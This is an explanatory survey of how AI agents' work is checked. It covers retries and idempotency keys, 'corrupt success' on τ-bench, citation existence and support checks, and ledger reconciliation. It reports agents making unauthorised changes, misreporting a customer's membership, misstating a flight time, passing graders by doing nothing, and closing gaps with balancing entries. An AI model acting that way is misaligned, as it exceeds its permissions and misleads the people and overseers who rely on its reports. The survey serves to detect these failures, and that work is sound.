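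A clean difference shows only that one run went well. Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in 5 of 32 runs on the approval task, so a single trial would have missed the problem about 84% of the time. At that rate, you need 18 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. None of Khurdi's 20 tasks caused damage in every run of any model. However, Khurdi designed the tasks to produce occasional damage, so damage that appears in only some runs may be less common in ordinary work.

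### Checking before a retry

An agent can also read the state while it is still working. This matters most when a tool call times out. If the first refund went through and the agent sends it again without checking, the customer gets 120 dollars.

Mansoor and colleagues propose checking the postcondition before any retry. The check has three possible results. "True" means the intended change is there, so the agent should stop. "False" means it isn't, so the agent can try again. "Unknown" means the reading is inconclusive, so the agent should wait and read again. If the payments system takes up to a minute to display a refund, finding none after two seconds should count as "unknown".

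The check must only read the record, so that it is safe to repeat. A check that sends another request could create the duplicate it is supposed to prevent. The check must also cover the whole effect of the action. For an invoice, it must confirm the amount as well as the row's existence, because a partial write can create a row with the wrong amount.

Suppose that after a timeout the action has already taken effect with probability $p$. Retrying without checking then creates a duplicate with probability $p$. If the agent checks first and retries only if it finds no effect, and the check misses an existing effect with probability $m$, the probability of a duplicate drops to $pm$. With $p = 0.7$ and $m = 0.1$, that is 7% instead of 70%. Waiting for delayed updates before checking reduces $m$.

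An idempotency key can prevent most of the remaining duplicates. The agent sends this label with the request and reuses it in any retry, and a server that supports such keys performs the action only once per key. Mansoor and colleagues build the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time window. With this design, a customer who is owed two identical refunds might get only one if the agent sends both within the same window.

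The method was tested in a simulated environment with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The environment produced timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts at low, medium and high rates. For timeouts, the probabilities were 5%, 20% and 35%. There were 300 runs in total, 25 for each combination of task, rate and method.

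| Task | Fault level | Success: blind retry | Success: check first | Duplicates: blind retry | Duplicates: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
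| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking first reduced duplicates in all six settings, and four of the reductions were statistically significant at the 5% level. However, the blind-retry agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore shows that blind retries are harmful, but not how often an agent with ordinary instructions would make them.

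In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked the state but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and made duplicates in 20%. The full method, which could retry after a "false" result, succeeded in about 72% and made duplicates in 28%. With blind retries, the figures were 58% and 42%. A retry can fix a problem or cause one. The gap between the first two results may be chance, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

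The published procedure checks the state only after an ambiguous reply. It accepts a clear "success" without checking, so it would miss a partial write that the tool reported as complete. Checking after every call would be slow, but agents could at least check the state after calls that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that on τ-bench each additional mistake in such a call cut the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and 96% in retail tasks.

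### The right state by the wrong procedure

The invoice results show that an agent can reach the correct final state and still make duplicates. At the high fault level, the blind-retry agent succeeded in 96% of runs and made duplicates in 76%, so at least 72% of its runs did both.

Cao and colleagues examined a broader version of this problem, which they call corrupt success: the agent reaches the right state but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer on the way. They ran agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as a judge. It received the company's rules, the task's expected solution and the full transcript, and had to decide whether the agent had:

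- followed the rules;
- described the rules accurately;
- done what it claimed to have done;
- reported data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

A run kept its success only if it met all six conditions.

| Agent's model | Retail: original success | Retail: all conditions met | Airline: original success | Airline: all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
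| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes broke at least one condition, depending on the model and setting. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original measure but lower on the stricter one.

Some of these violations are bad outcomes that the database doesn't record. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human colleague taking over. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, but the colleague might have paid compensation the customer wasn't entitled to. In another run, the agent booked the right flights but told the customer that an 11 pm departure was at 5 pm.

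The results depend heavily on the judge. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs it flagged and confirmed about 94–95% of them. Removing the false alarms lowers the airline figure for GPT-5 from 27% to about 25%, and for Mistral-Large-3 from 78% to about 75%. The researchers reviewed only flagged runs, so their check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have biased the results in its favour.

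This high confirmation rate is consistent with Advani's finding that judges are poor at spotting false success. When violations are common, most of a judge's flags tend to be right, even if it misses many violations. The two studies also cover different runs, since a false success fails the state check and a corrupt success passes it.

Another problem is deciding what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received a perfect score. But across all the Claude runs in the study, 449 of the 723 violations were for sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The protocol forbade this, but it doesn't necessarily harm the customer. Cao and colleagues likewise treat every violation as disqualifying, however small. Their percentages show that a state check leaves a lot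 unexamined, but they don't measure how many customers would have had reason to complain.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can leave the system in the right state without doing the right work. The empty-response agent described earlier is an extreme case. It passed the 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks that call for a refusal, and it would also pass 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend target states complex enough that trivial behaviour is unlikely to reach them. They also recommend accepting every valid end state, so that the new booking for the customer with the family emergency would not be marked as a failure.

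A refusal task can't have a complex target in the database, because the right outcome is no change. One solution is to also check the record of the run for evidence of work. The task with the false Gold member did this by requiring the agent to look up the customer's profile, so an agent that did nothing would fail. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench avoid the problem because the phone starts out broken and doing nothing leaves it broken. For any other state check, running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find out how many tasks can be passed without doing any work.

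Others have since repaired parts of τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or description, and Princeton also publishes a set of the other 26. The faults it removed include wrong passenger details in the expected answers, and targets that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's rules, so that an agent that followed the rules would have failed. The smaller set is fairer to good agents, but it could still include tasks where the correct action is to refuse, and an agent that does nothing would pass those.

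Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes fixes to the simulated customers, some of whom ended conversations too early. In March 2026 the maintainers released corrected tasks as τ³-bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* page. So older agents' scores on the original tasks aren't directly comparable with newer results. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page now lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning the best agents score too high for the benchmark to separate them well.

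## Citations: from a working link to a supported claim

The tax memo from the billing job changes no record that a state check could read. To check it, someone has to follow its citations, which point from the memo's sentences to the sources behind them. (A figure in a research paper can likewise cite a results file, and a ledger entry an invoice, as the section on reconciliation describes.)

### Five questions about one citation

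*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, describes an agent that answered a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 stayed at about 91%, and cited an article by its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The number belongs to a real article, but that article is an ophthalmology study with no mention of vaccines. The agent gave the wrong number even though its claim was roughly correct and it named the right trial in its text.

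Five questions separate what went right from what went wrong:

- Existence: is there such a source?
- Identity: is it the source that the text names?
- Topic: is it about the same subject as the sentence?
- Support: does it say what the sentence claims?
- Truth: is the sentence true?

| Claim and cited source | Existence | Identity | Topic | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine efficacy; an ophthalmology study | yes | no | no | no | roughly |
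| "A Taylor series is a finite sum"; a calculus textbook | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tax rule for refunds; a bulletin from before the reform | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A correct tax rule; an invented link | no | – | – | – | yes |

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted the Taylor series claim and other errors in a report to test citation checkers. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

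An existence check needs only the link or number. An identity check compares the title and authors in the citation with those of the source, so it can't work if the citation is a bare link. A person or a judge model has to read the source to check its topic and whether it supports the claim. Checking whether the claim is true may require evidence from outside the source, such as the later tax law.

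Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that checking whether a passage supports a sentence is a poor test of whether the sentence is true. They ran such a check on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions labelled by whether the study's conclusion is yes or no. The checker's verdicts agreed with the labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers intended this result, because they had designed the checker to compare a sentence with a passage.

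### Invented links and dead links

Software can check whether a cited page exists by requesting it. An error shows that the link doesn't work now, but not why. The page may have disappeared since the search engine indexed it, or the agent may have made up the address.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to separate stale links from invented ones. It counts a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy of the page from any date, and as invented otherwise.

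The ten systems tested were OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research agents and search-equipped versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some in more than one size. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of invented links and Google's Deep Research agent had the highest. These systems are several generations old, so current ones may have lower rates.

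The archive test can help a developer find out why links are dead. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's Deep Research agent were dead, but only 3.5% were invented. Most of its dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them in an out-of-date search index. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, the archive had no copy of any dead page, so those models may have written the addresses from memory. A fresher index would reduce stale links, and letting an agent cite only pages it has opened would prevent most invented ones.

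Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but one error they describe inflates the rates. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied counts as invented once the page goes offline. The test can also miss invented links, because some sites return a page for any address and the archive may have stored such a page.

A check can also wrongly count a source as missing when a server has only refused the request. Many publishers block automated requests, so Rao and colleagues didn't count a link as dead if it returned the error code for a refusal. When they reopened 383 of these links in a real browser, 99.7% led to a live page or an access barrier on a working site. Jeong's first existence check treated temporary refusals from an overloaded database as missing records, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold.

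### A link checker as feedback

Rao and colleagues also gave models the archive test as a tool. The tool labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can then replace the link and check again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same 435 expert-written questions with this tool.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Reduction | Links labelled unknown |
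|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 times | 20.2% |

"Dead" here includes invented links, and the rates with the tool are for final answers. Of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed while working on its answers, the tool labelled 2.4% as dead or probably invented.

The final rates are probably too low, because the tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links. In an earlier run, 11% of a sample of such links were dead when opened in a browser. If the same share applied here, another one or two links in every hundred would be dead. That is more than the tool found in the final answers, but the improvement would still be large.

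A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, gained less from the tool. In a preliminary experiment, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. As with the command-line agents described earlier, the check helped only a model that could act on the result.

This feedback covers only whether the linked page exists. An agent could replace an invented link with a link to a publisher's home page, and the tool would label the new link live. Rao and colleagues didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them.

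### Invented references in published papers

Two audits published in 2026 show how many invented references have reached the scientific literature, mostly in papers that people submitted under their own names. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one of them, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*. They examined 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, an archive of full texts. The share of papers containing an invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

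The audit's software first looked up each reference's PubMed number and compared the article it found with the title in the reference. If they differed, it searched four databases for the cited title. It counted a title found under another number as a reference error, like the vaccine citation, and a title found in none of the databases as invented. The audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as invented probably wasn't. According to Practical Neurology, the audit didn't measure how many invented references it missed.

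Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives were invented. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles are always missing because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they didn't label any individual reference as invented. Instead, they measured the share of missing titles before chatbots became common and counted only the later increase above that share. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science. If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

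The two audits' estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz's figures for late 2025 imply that roughly 0.013% of the references checked were invented. The estimates may differ mainly because the Topaz audit excluded references without a PubMed number, which were 23% of the total according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed number, so invented references are probably concentrated in the excluded group. If about 1.1% of that group were invented, the two audits would agree. Zhao's method could also overestimate the total, because anything else that made recent titles harder to find would add to the excess.

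Human review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Once published, such references also make later existence checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry once someone cites it. Zhao's method accepts a title if several papers have cited it consistently, so it would also pass an invented paper that enough papers had cited in the same way.

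### Real sources that don't support the sentence

Jeong checked whether citations from three open-weight models existed and supported their claims. The models could search ten biomedical databases with tools. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only 0.7% pointed to a record that didn't exist, probably because the tools supplied real identifiers to copy. Jeong then used two other models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, to judge from the titles and abstracts whether each cited record supported its claim.

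| Model | Citations judged | Support (GLM-5.1) | Partial support (GLM-5.1) | No support (GLM-5.1) | No support (Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Jeong calls citations with no support "wrong-paper" citations. They made up 15.9% of the total under one judge and 10.6% under the other. Both percentages mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which produced the most citations. If each model counted equally, GLM-5.1's figure would be 30%.

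A person without medical training also labelled 50 citations, chosen to include many suspicious ones, and marked 6 as not supporting their claims. Opus 4.7 had flagged 11 of the same 50, and GLM-5.1 had flagged 18. The model judges may have been too strict, or the person may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but didn't establish the specific claim. A reader of the agent's answer is likely to make the same mistake. Jeong leaves the question to medical experts.

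Answer keys can have the same problem. Jeong had a model write reference answers for some of the questions. Nearly all the citations in these answers led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers didn't support the claims. A benchmark that treated the cited papers as the right sources would penalise an agent for finding better ones.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on the open web. Software split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But a judge model found that the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the sentences. For GPT-5.4, one of 2,159 link checks failed, but the pages supported only 48% of its sentences.

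### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make, including searches.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: sentences supported | Claude Opus 4.6: sentences supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Citation support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, yet at least 92% of links still worked and at least 92% of pages were still on topic. Checking only the links would have revealed almost none of the decline.

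Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately. How the software assigned citations could also explain some of the drop. If a passage has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every earlier uncited sentence. More searching might produce longer passages, with more sentences that the source was never meant to cover. Some samples may also be small, since 80% could be four sentences out of five. The overall decline is still convincing because it appears in both models over most of the range.

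Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, give more direct evidence that combining sources causes errors. They examined three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another, and judged each agent only against the material it received. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries had errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the pages from a search at once made errors in 62% of sentences. The systems use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

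In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the agent that assembled the reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support, which have to be removed. In the rest, the material contained the information but the citation was missing or incomplete, so only the citation needs fixing. Hirsch and colleagues told the assembling agent not to use uncited notes, and replaced the intermediate notes with excerpts from the sources. These changes raised the share of claims that their citations supported by about five percentage points.

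The automatic method for sorting errors is itself imperfect. It chose the same label as human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences.

### Why the rates differ

These studies counted different things, so their figures of 3%, 16% and 61% can't be compared as rates of unsupported AI citations.

| Study | What counts as unsupported | What the checker read | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | The source gives no support, even partial | Title and abstract | 11–16%, depending on the judge |
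| Onweller and colleagues | The facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain | The web page | 23–61% across leading commercial models |
| Goo and colleagues | The checker finds that the passage doesn't support the sentence | The full passage given to the model | 3–18%, depending on the checker |

The share of citations counted as unsupported depends heavily on how partial support is treated. In Jeong's study, GLM-5.1 found full support for 37% of citations. If every partial case counted as a failure, the unsupported share would rise from 16% to 63%, close to the worst result in Onweller's study. Jeong tried a stricter yes-or-no judgement on 25 partial cases, and 10 became failures. On that basis, Jeong puts the upper limit at about 25%.

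A check can also miss support if it reads only part of the source, such as a paper's abstract. Using the full text made little difference when Jeong repeated the check on 149 papers, where the share without support was 16.1%. But Goo and colleagues warn that reading only the beginning of a passage can inflate the unsupported share several times over. Onweller's topic check read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support check had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

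The tasks also differed. Goo and colleagues gave each model a fixed set of passages, so the models could make mistakes only in the writing. Onweller's agents also had to search the open web and choose pages.

### How much depends on the checker

Goo and colleagues applied five checkers to the same answers to isolate the effect of the checker. The most lenient flagged about 3% of citations and the strictest up to about 18%. They also ran the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, where people had labelled whether each passage supports the claim.

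| Checker | Unsupported claims detected | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% is false rejections. That may be right, but the rates in the table can't apply to the agents' citations. A checker's overall flag rate is a weighted average of its two rates in the table, so it must lie between them. A checker that rejected 75% of supported claims would flag at least 75% of all citations, and none flagged more than about 18%. The SciFact claims were probably harder to match with their sources than sentences a model wrote with the source passage in its context. A checker's error rates on a public test set may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on an agent's work.

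The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences. For each pair, they calculated

$$\frac{2b}{2b + x + y}$$

where $b$ is the number of citations that both checkers flagged, and $x$ and $y$ are the numbers that only one or the other flagged. The result is 1 if they flag the same citations and 0 if they have no flags in common. It was between 0.27 and 0.30. For supported citations, the equivalent figure was at least 0.90.

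Differences in strictness could explain a low figure for one pair of checkers. If one flags 3% of citations and the other flags those same citations and more, for a total of 18%, the figure is only 0.29. But three checkers with flag rates between 3% and 18% can't all differ that much from one another, so at least some pairs must have disagreed about which citations were worse.

Leung and colleagues tested eight judge models on the same kind of support check that Onweller's study used. Their test report had 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors, and a person reviewed every label. The judges caught about 86% of even the subtlest errors, but rejected between 18% and 47% of the supported claims, depending on the model. Price didn't predict accuracy, and the differences between the eight judges on support were within the margin of error.

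This suggests that Onweller's scores are too low, and the arithmetic for imperfect checks gives a rough correction. If $p$ is the share that passes the check, $d$ the detection rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, the share that is really supported is

$$s = \frac{p - (1 - d)}{d - r}$$

Suppose the judge detected 95% of unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected 20% of supported ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 54% would then mean that 66% of its sentences were supported, and the range across the leading models would move from 39–77% to about 45–96%. The false rejection rate can't have been much higher than 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, because 77% of its sentences passed. Even with this correction, the weaker models' sources fail to support a large share of their sentences.

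### A flagging rule with a guaranteed catch rate

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the score below which a person reviews the citation. Goo and colleagues choose it with split conformal prediction, which can guarantee a detection rate even if the checker is poor.

The method needs $n$ citations that people have already found to be unsupported. The checker gives each one a score $s$ from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that support is more likely. The user sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a tolerance $\alpha$, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through. The threshold is then

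$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule flags every new citation with a score of $\tau$ or less.

With 19 examples and a tolerance of 10%, $k$ is 18. If the 18th lowest score is 0.61, the rule flags any citation that scores 0.61 or lower. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same kind of work as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The rule catches it in the lowest 18 places, which gives a probability of 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise that probability.

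The guarantee holds however accurate the checker is, but a poor checker makes more work for the reviewer. It gives many unsupported citations high scores, which pushes the threshold up, so the rule flags more good citations too. With fewer than nine examples, no threshold can guarantee 90%, and the only safe rule is to flag everything.

If a report contains 20 unsupported citations, a 90% guarantee means that the rule accepts at most two of them on average. The rule doesn't limit false rejections or test whether a supported claim is true. The 90% is an average over possible sets of examples, so the actual rate with any one set can be lower. With 19 examples, the standard deviation of the actual rate is about 7 percentage points, and with 199 it is about 2.

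The one assumption is exchangeability, meaning the examples and the new unsupported citations could be swapped without changing the probabilities. Goo and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters. They set the threshold with QASA, a set of questions about research papers, using other passages from the same paper as the unsupported examples. These were easy to recognise, with an average score of 0.20. On new examples of the same kind, the rule caught 90%, as intended. On SciFact's unsupported claims, which averaged 0.50, the same threshold caught only 37%. In the report with 20 unsupported citations, about 13 would get through instead of two.

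The small amount of review needed also depends on the easy examples. With the QASA threshold, the rule flagged only about 3% of citations from OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, and 6% from PaperQA2, a similar system. A threshold that caught 90% of harder errors would flag more citations.

Goo and colleagues also try to repair a flagged citation before it goes to a person. A simple word-matching program looks for a better passage among those the agent had, and the checker then tests whether that passage supports the sentence. On QASA, the program ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But on real agent answers, most of the flagged claims that were actually unsupported had no supporting passage for the program to find.

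The company with the tax memo would therefore need examples of unsupported citations from its own agent's memos, labelled by someone who had read the sources. It would need new examples after switching to another agent or checker, since either change could affect the scores.

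## Reconciliation: making two independent records agree

The last part of the billing job is a reconciliation. The agent has to match the company's ledger, which lists the company's transactions, with the bank's statement for March and explain every difference. Either record may be wrong, unlike in a citation check, where the source is assumed to be correct.

### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose a company's ledger shows a balance of $10,000 at the end of March and its bank statement shows $10,730. Two items explain most of the gap. The company has sent a $500 cheque that the recipient hasn't cashed, so the money has left the ledger balance but not the bank balance. The bank has also paid $30 of interest that nobody has entered in the ledger.

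| | Ledger | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the end of March | 10,000 | 10,730 |
| Uncashed cheque | | −500 |
| Unrecorded interest | +30 | |
| Corrected balance | 10,030 | 10,230 |

That leaves 200 dollars unexplained. The agent goes through the statement line by line and finds a customer's payment of 200 dollars on 28 March that is missing from the ledger. It records the payment, and both balances come to 10,230.

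The agent could also have skipped the search and entered 200 dollars of "miscellaneous income". This is a balancing entry, an amount with no real transaction behind it, entered only to make two totals agree. Both balances still come to 10,230, so a program that tests only whether the difference is zero passes both versions. But with the balancing entry, the customer who already paid the 200 dollars will get a reminder to pay it.

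The 200-dollar gap may also be the net result of larger errors. If the ledger lacks a 950-dollar payment from a customer and a 750-dollar payment to a supplier, the difference is still 200 dollars, and a balancing entry would hide both omissions. The software vendor Summation gives an example from forecasting. A model applied a monthly growth rate only once for the whole year, which left December's revenue about 16% too low. Another error offset this one, and the final cash figure was within 1% of the right answer. Accountants therefore match individual items as well as totals, and look for a document behind every unmatched item.

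A legitimate entry can look just like a balancing entry, whose amount is worked out from the gap it closes. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, includes a manufacturer that recorded a British supplier's invoice as a debt of $49,601.24 and later paid $51,422.78. The ledger needs an entry of $1,821.54 to close the gap. The documents show that the invoice was for £37,480.16 and that the pound rose from $1.3234 to $1.3720 before the payment. Multiplying the invoice by each rate gives the two dollar amounts, so the entry is a real currency loss.

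### Adjusting flow meters

Engineers use the same word for a procedure that deliberately changes the numbers. In a chemical plant, data reconciliation means adjusting the readings of several meters until they satisfy a physical balance, for example that everything flowing into a junction also flows out. If the readings are $m_i$ and their typical errors are $\sigma_i$, the engineer looks for the values $x_i$ that minimise

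$$\sum_i \frac{(x_i - m_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax = 0$$

where each row of the matrix $A$ expresses one balance. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

$$x = m - VA^{\mathsf T}(AVA^{\mathsf T})^{-1}Am$$

where $V$ is a diagonal matrix of the squared errors $\sigma_i^2$. With a single balance, as at one junction, the formula shares out the imbalance in proportion to those squared errors.

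Suppose one pipe splits into two. The inlet meter reads 100 with a typical error of 2, and the outlet meters read 61 and 42 with typical errors of 1. The outlets add up to 103, which is 3 more than the inlet. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so the inlet takes four sixths of the correction and each outlet takes one sixth. The adjusted flows are 102, 60.5 and 41.5, and they balance.

This is legitimate because every meter is slightly wrong, the engineer knows roughly by how much, and the true flows must balance. Combining the three readings gives a better estimate than any one of them. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the inlet flow drops from 2 to about 1.2. The missing 200 dollars is not a measurement error of this kind. A customer either paid it or didn't, so splitting the difference would make both records wrong.

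Even in the plant, readings should be adjusted only when measurement error could plausibly explain the imbalance. The typical size of the imbalance should be $\sqrt{4+1+1}$, or about 2.4, so an imbalance of 3 is unremarkable. An imbalance of 15 would be about six times that and would suggest a leak or a broken meter. Spreading it over the three readings would hide the fault, much as a balancing entry does.

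### Double entry and control totals

Double-entry bookkeeping builds a check into the ledger itself. Every transaction goes into at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits, so the totals of all debits and all credits must match. When the billing company pays 90 dollars for software, it debits software expenses and credits cash. If someone types 90 on one side and 900 on the other, the totals differ by 810. (Bookkeepers know that a slipped zero or two swapped digits always produce a difference divisible by nine. The missing 200 dollars can't come from a single slip of that kind.)

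However, the same person usually writes both sides of an entry from the same invoice. If that person misreads the invoice, enters it twice or forgets it, debits still equal credits. And if they debit travel instead of software, the bank reconciliation won't catch the error either, because the right amount left the account on the right day and the bank has no record of the company's expense categories.

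A control total is a figure calculated before and after a batch of records goes through a process. For a batch of invoices, it might be the number of invoices or their combined value. Teams that move data between systems use the same idea, often checking the number of rows, the sum of a column, and a checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from the data, and almost any change to the data will alter it.

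Suppose the company moves its customers' balances to a new database. The table gives the result of each check for five possible events, with wrong verdicts in bold.

| What happens | Row count | Sum of balances | Checksum of each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who owes 60 dollars disappears | fail | fail | fail |
| Two customers' balances change places | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| One balance rises by 10 and another falls by 10 | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
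| The new system writes 60 as 60.00 | pass | pass | **fail** |
| A balance was already wrong in the old system | **pass** | **pass** | **pass** |

The checksum is the strictest of the three, but it also rejects the harmless change of format. Converting both copies to a common format first would prevent this. No comparison of the two databases can expose the last error, because the balance was already wrong in the old database and was copied correctly into the new one.

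### What independence adds

Agreement between two records is good evidence only because separate records seldom contain the same mistake. Suppose the ledger and the bank statement are each wrong about 2% of items, the errors are independent, and one in ten pairs of errors happens to match. Reconciliation then misses errors in $0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.1$ of all items, or one in 25,000. But if one item in 200 is wrong in both records because it came from the same faulty source, reconciliation misses all of those errors, which are 125 times as common.

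Records can lose their independence without anyone noticing. Many companies fill their ledger from an automatic feed of bank transactions. Comparing that ledger with the bank statement shows whether the feed works, but no longer tests whether the company expected those payments. The same problem arises when an agent writes the ledger and then summarizes the invoices itself.

Two figures may also be independent for one kind of error but not for another. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents three attempts each at 70 questions about scanned US Treasury publications. One question asked for the states' combined balance in the unemployment trust fund in June 1945. The scan shows 6,679,29?,407.45, with a faint digit that looks like a 6. Three calculations from the rest of the table show that the digit is an 8: receipts minus withdrawals, the grand total minus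 the railroad account, and the sum of the 51 state and territory balances. Only 11 of the 30 attempts gave the right answer, and 16 gave the figure with a 6.

The same office produced the rows and the totals, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much money the fund held. But a smudge on one cell doesn't affect the others, so the totals are very good evidence of what the clerk wrote in the smudged cell. Asking more agents to read that cell helps much less, because they all see the same smudge. Across the benchmark, 62% of the wrong numbers came from more than one agent. A majority vote would have solved at most 50 of the 70 tasks, although at least one attempt succeeded on 68.

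Agents sometimes calculated the totals but didn't act on them. In seven tasks, the figure printed in the document contradicts the totals in its own table, and the answer key follows the totals. Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts at those tasks, compared with 41% on other tasks. In 30 failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent still reported the printed figure. The instructions may partly explain this, since agents had been told to ground every figure in the documents, and some may have thought the printed number was safer.

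### Building a ledger from documents

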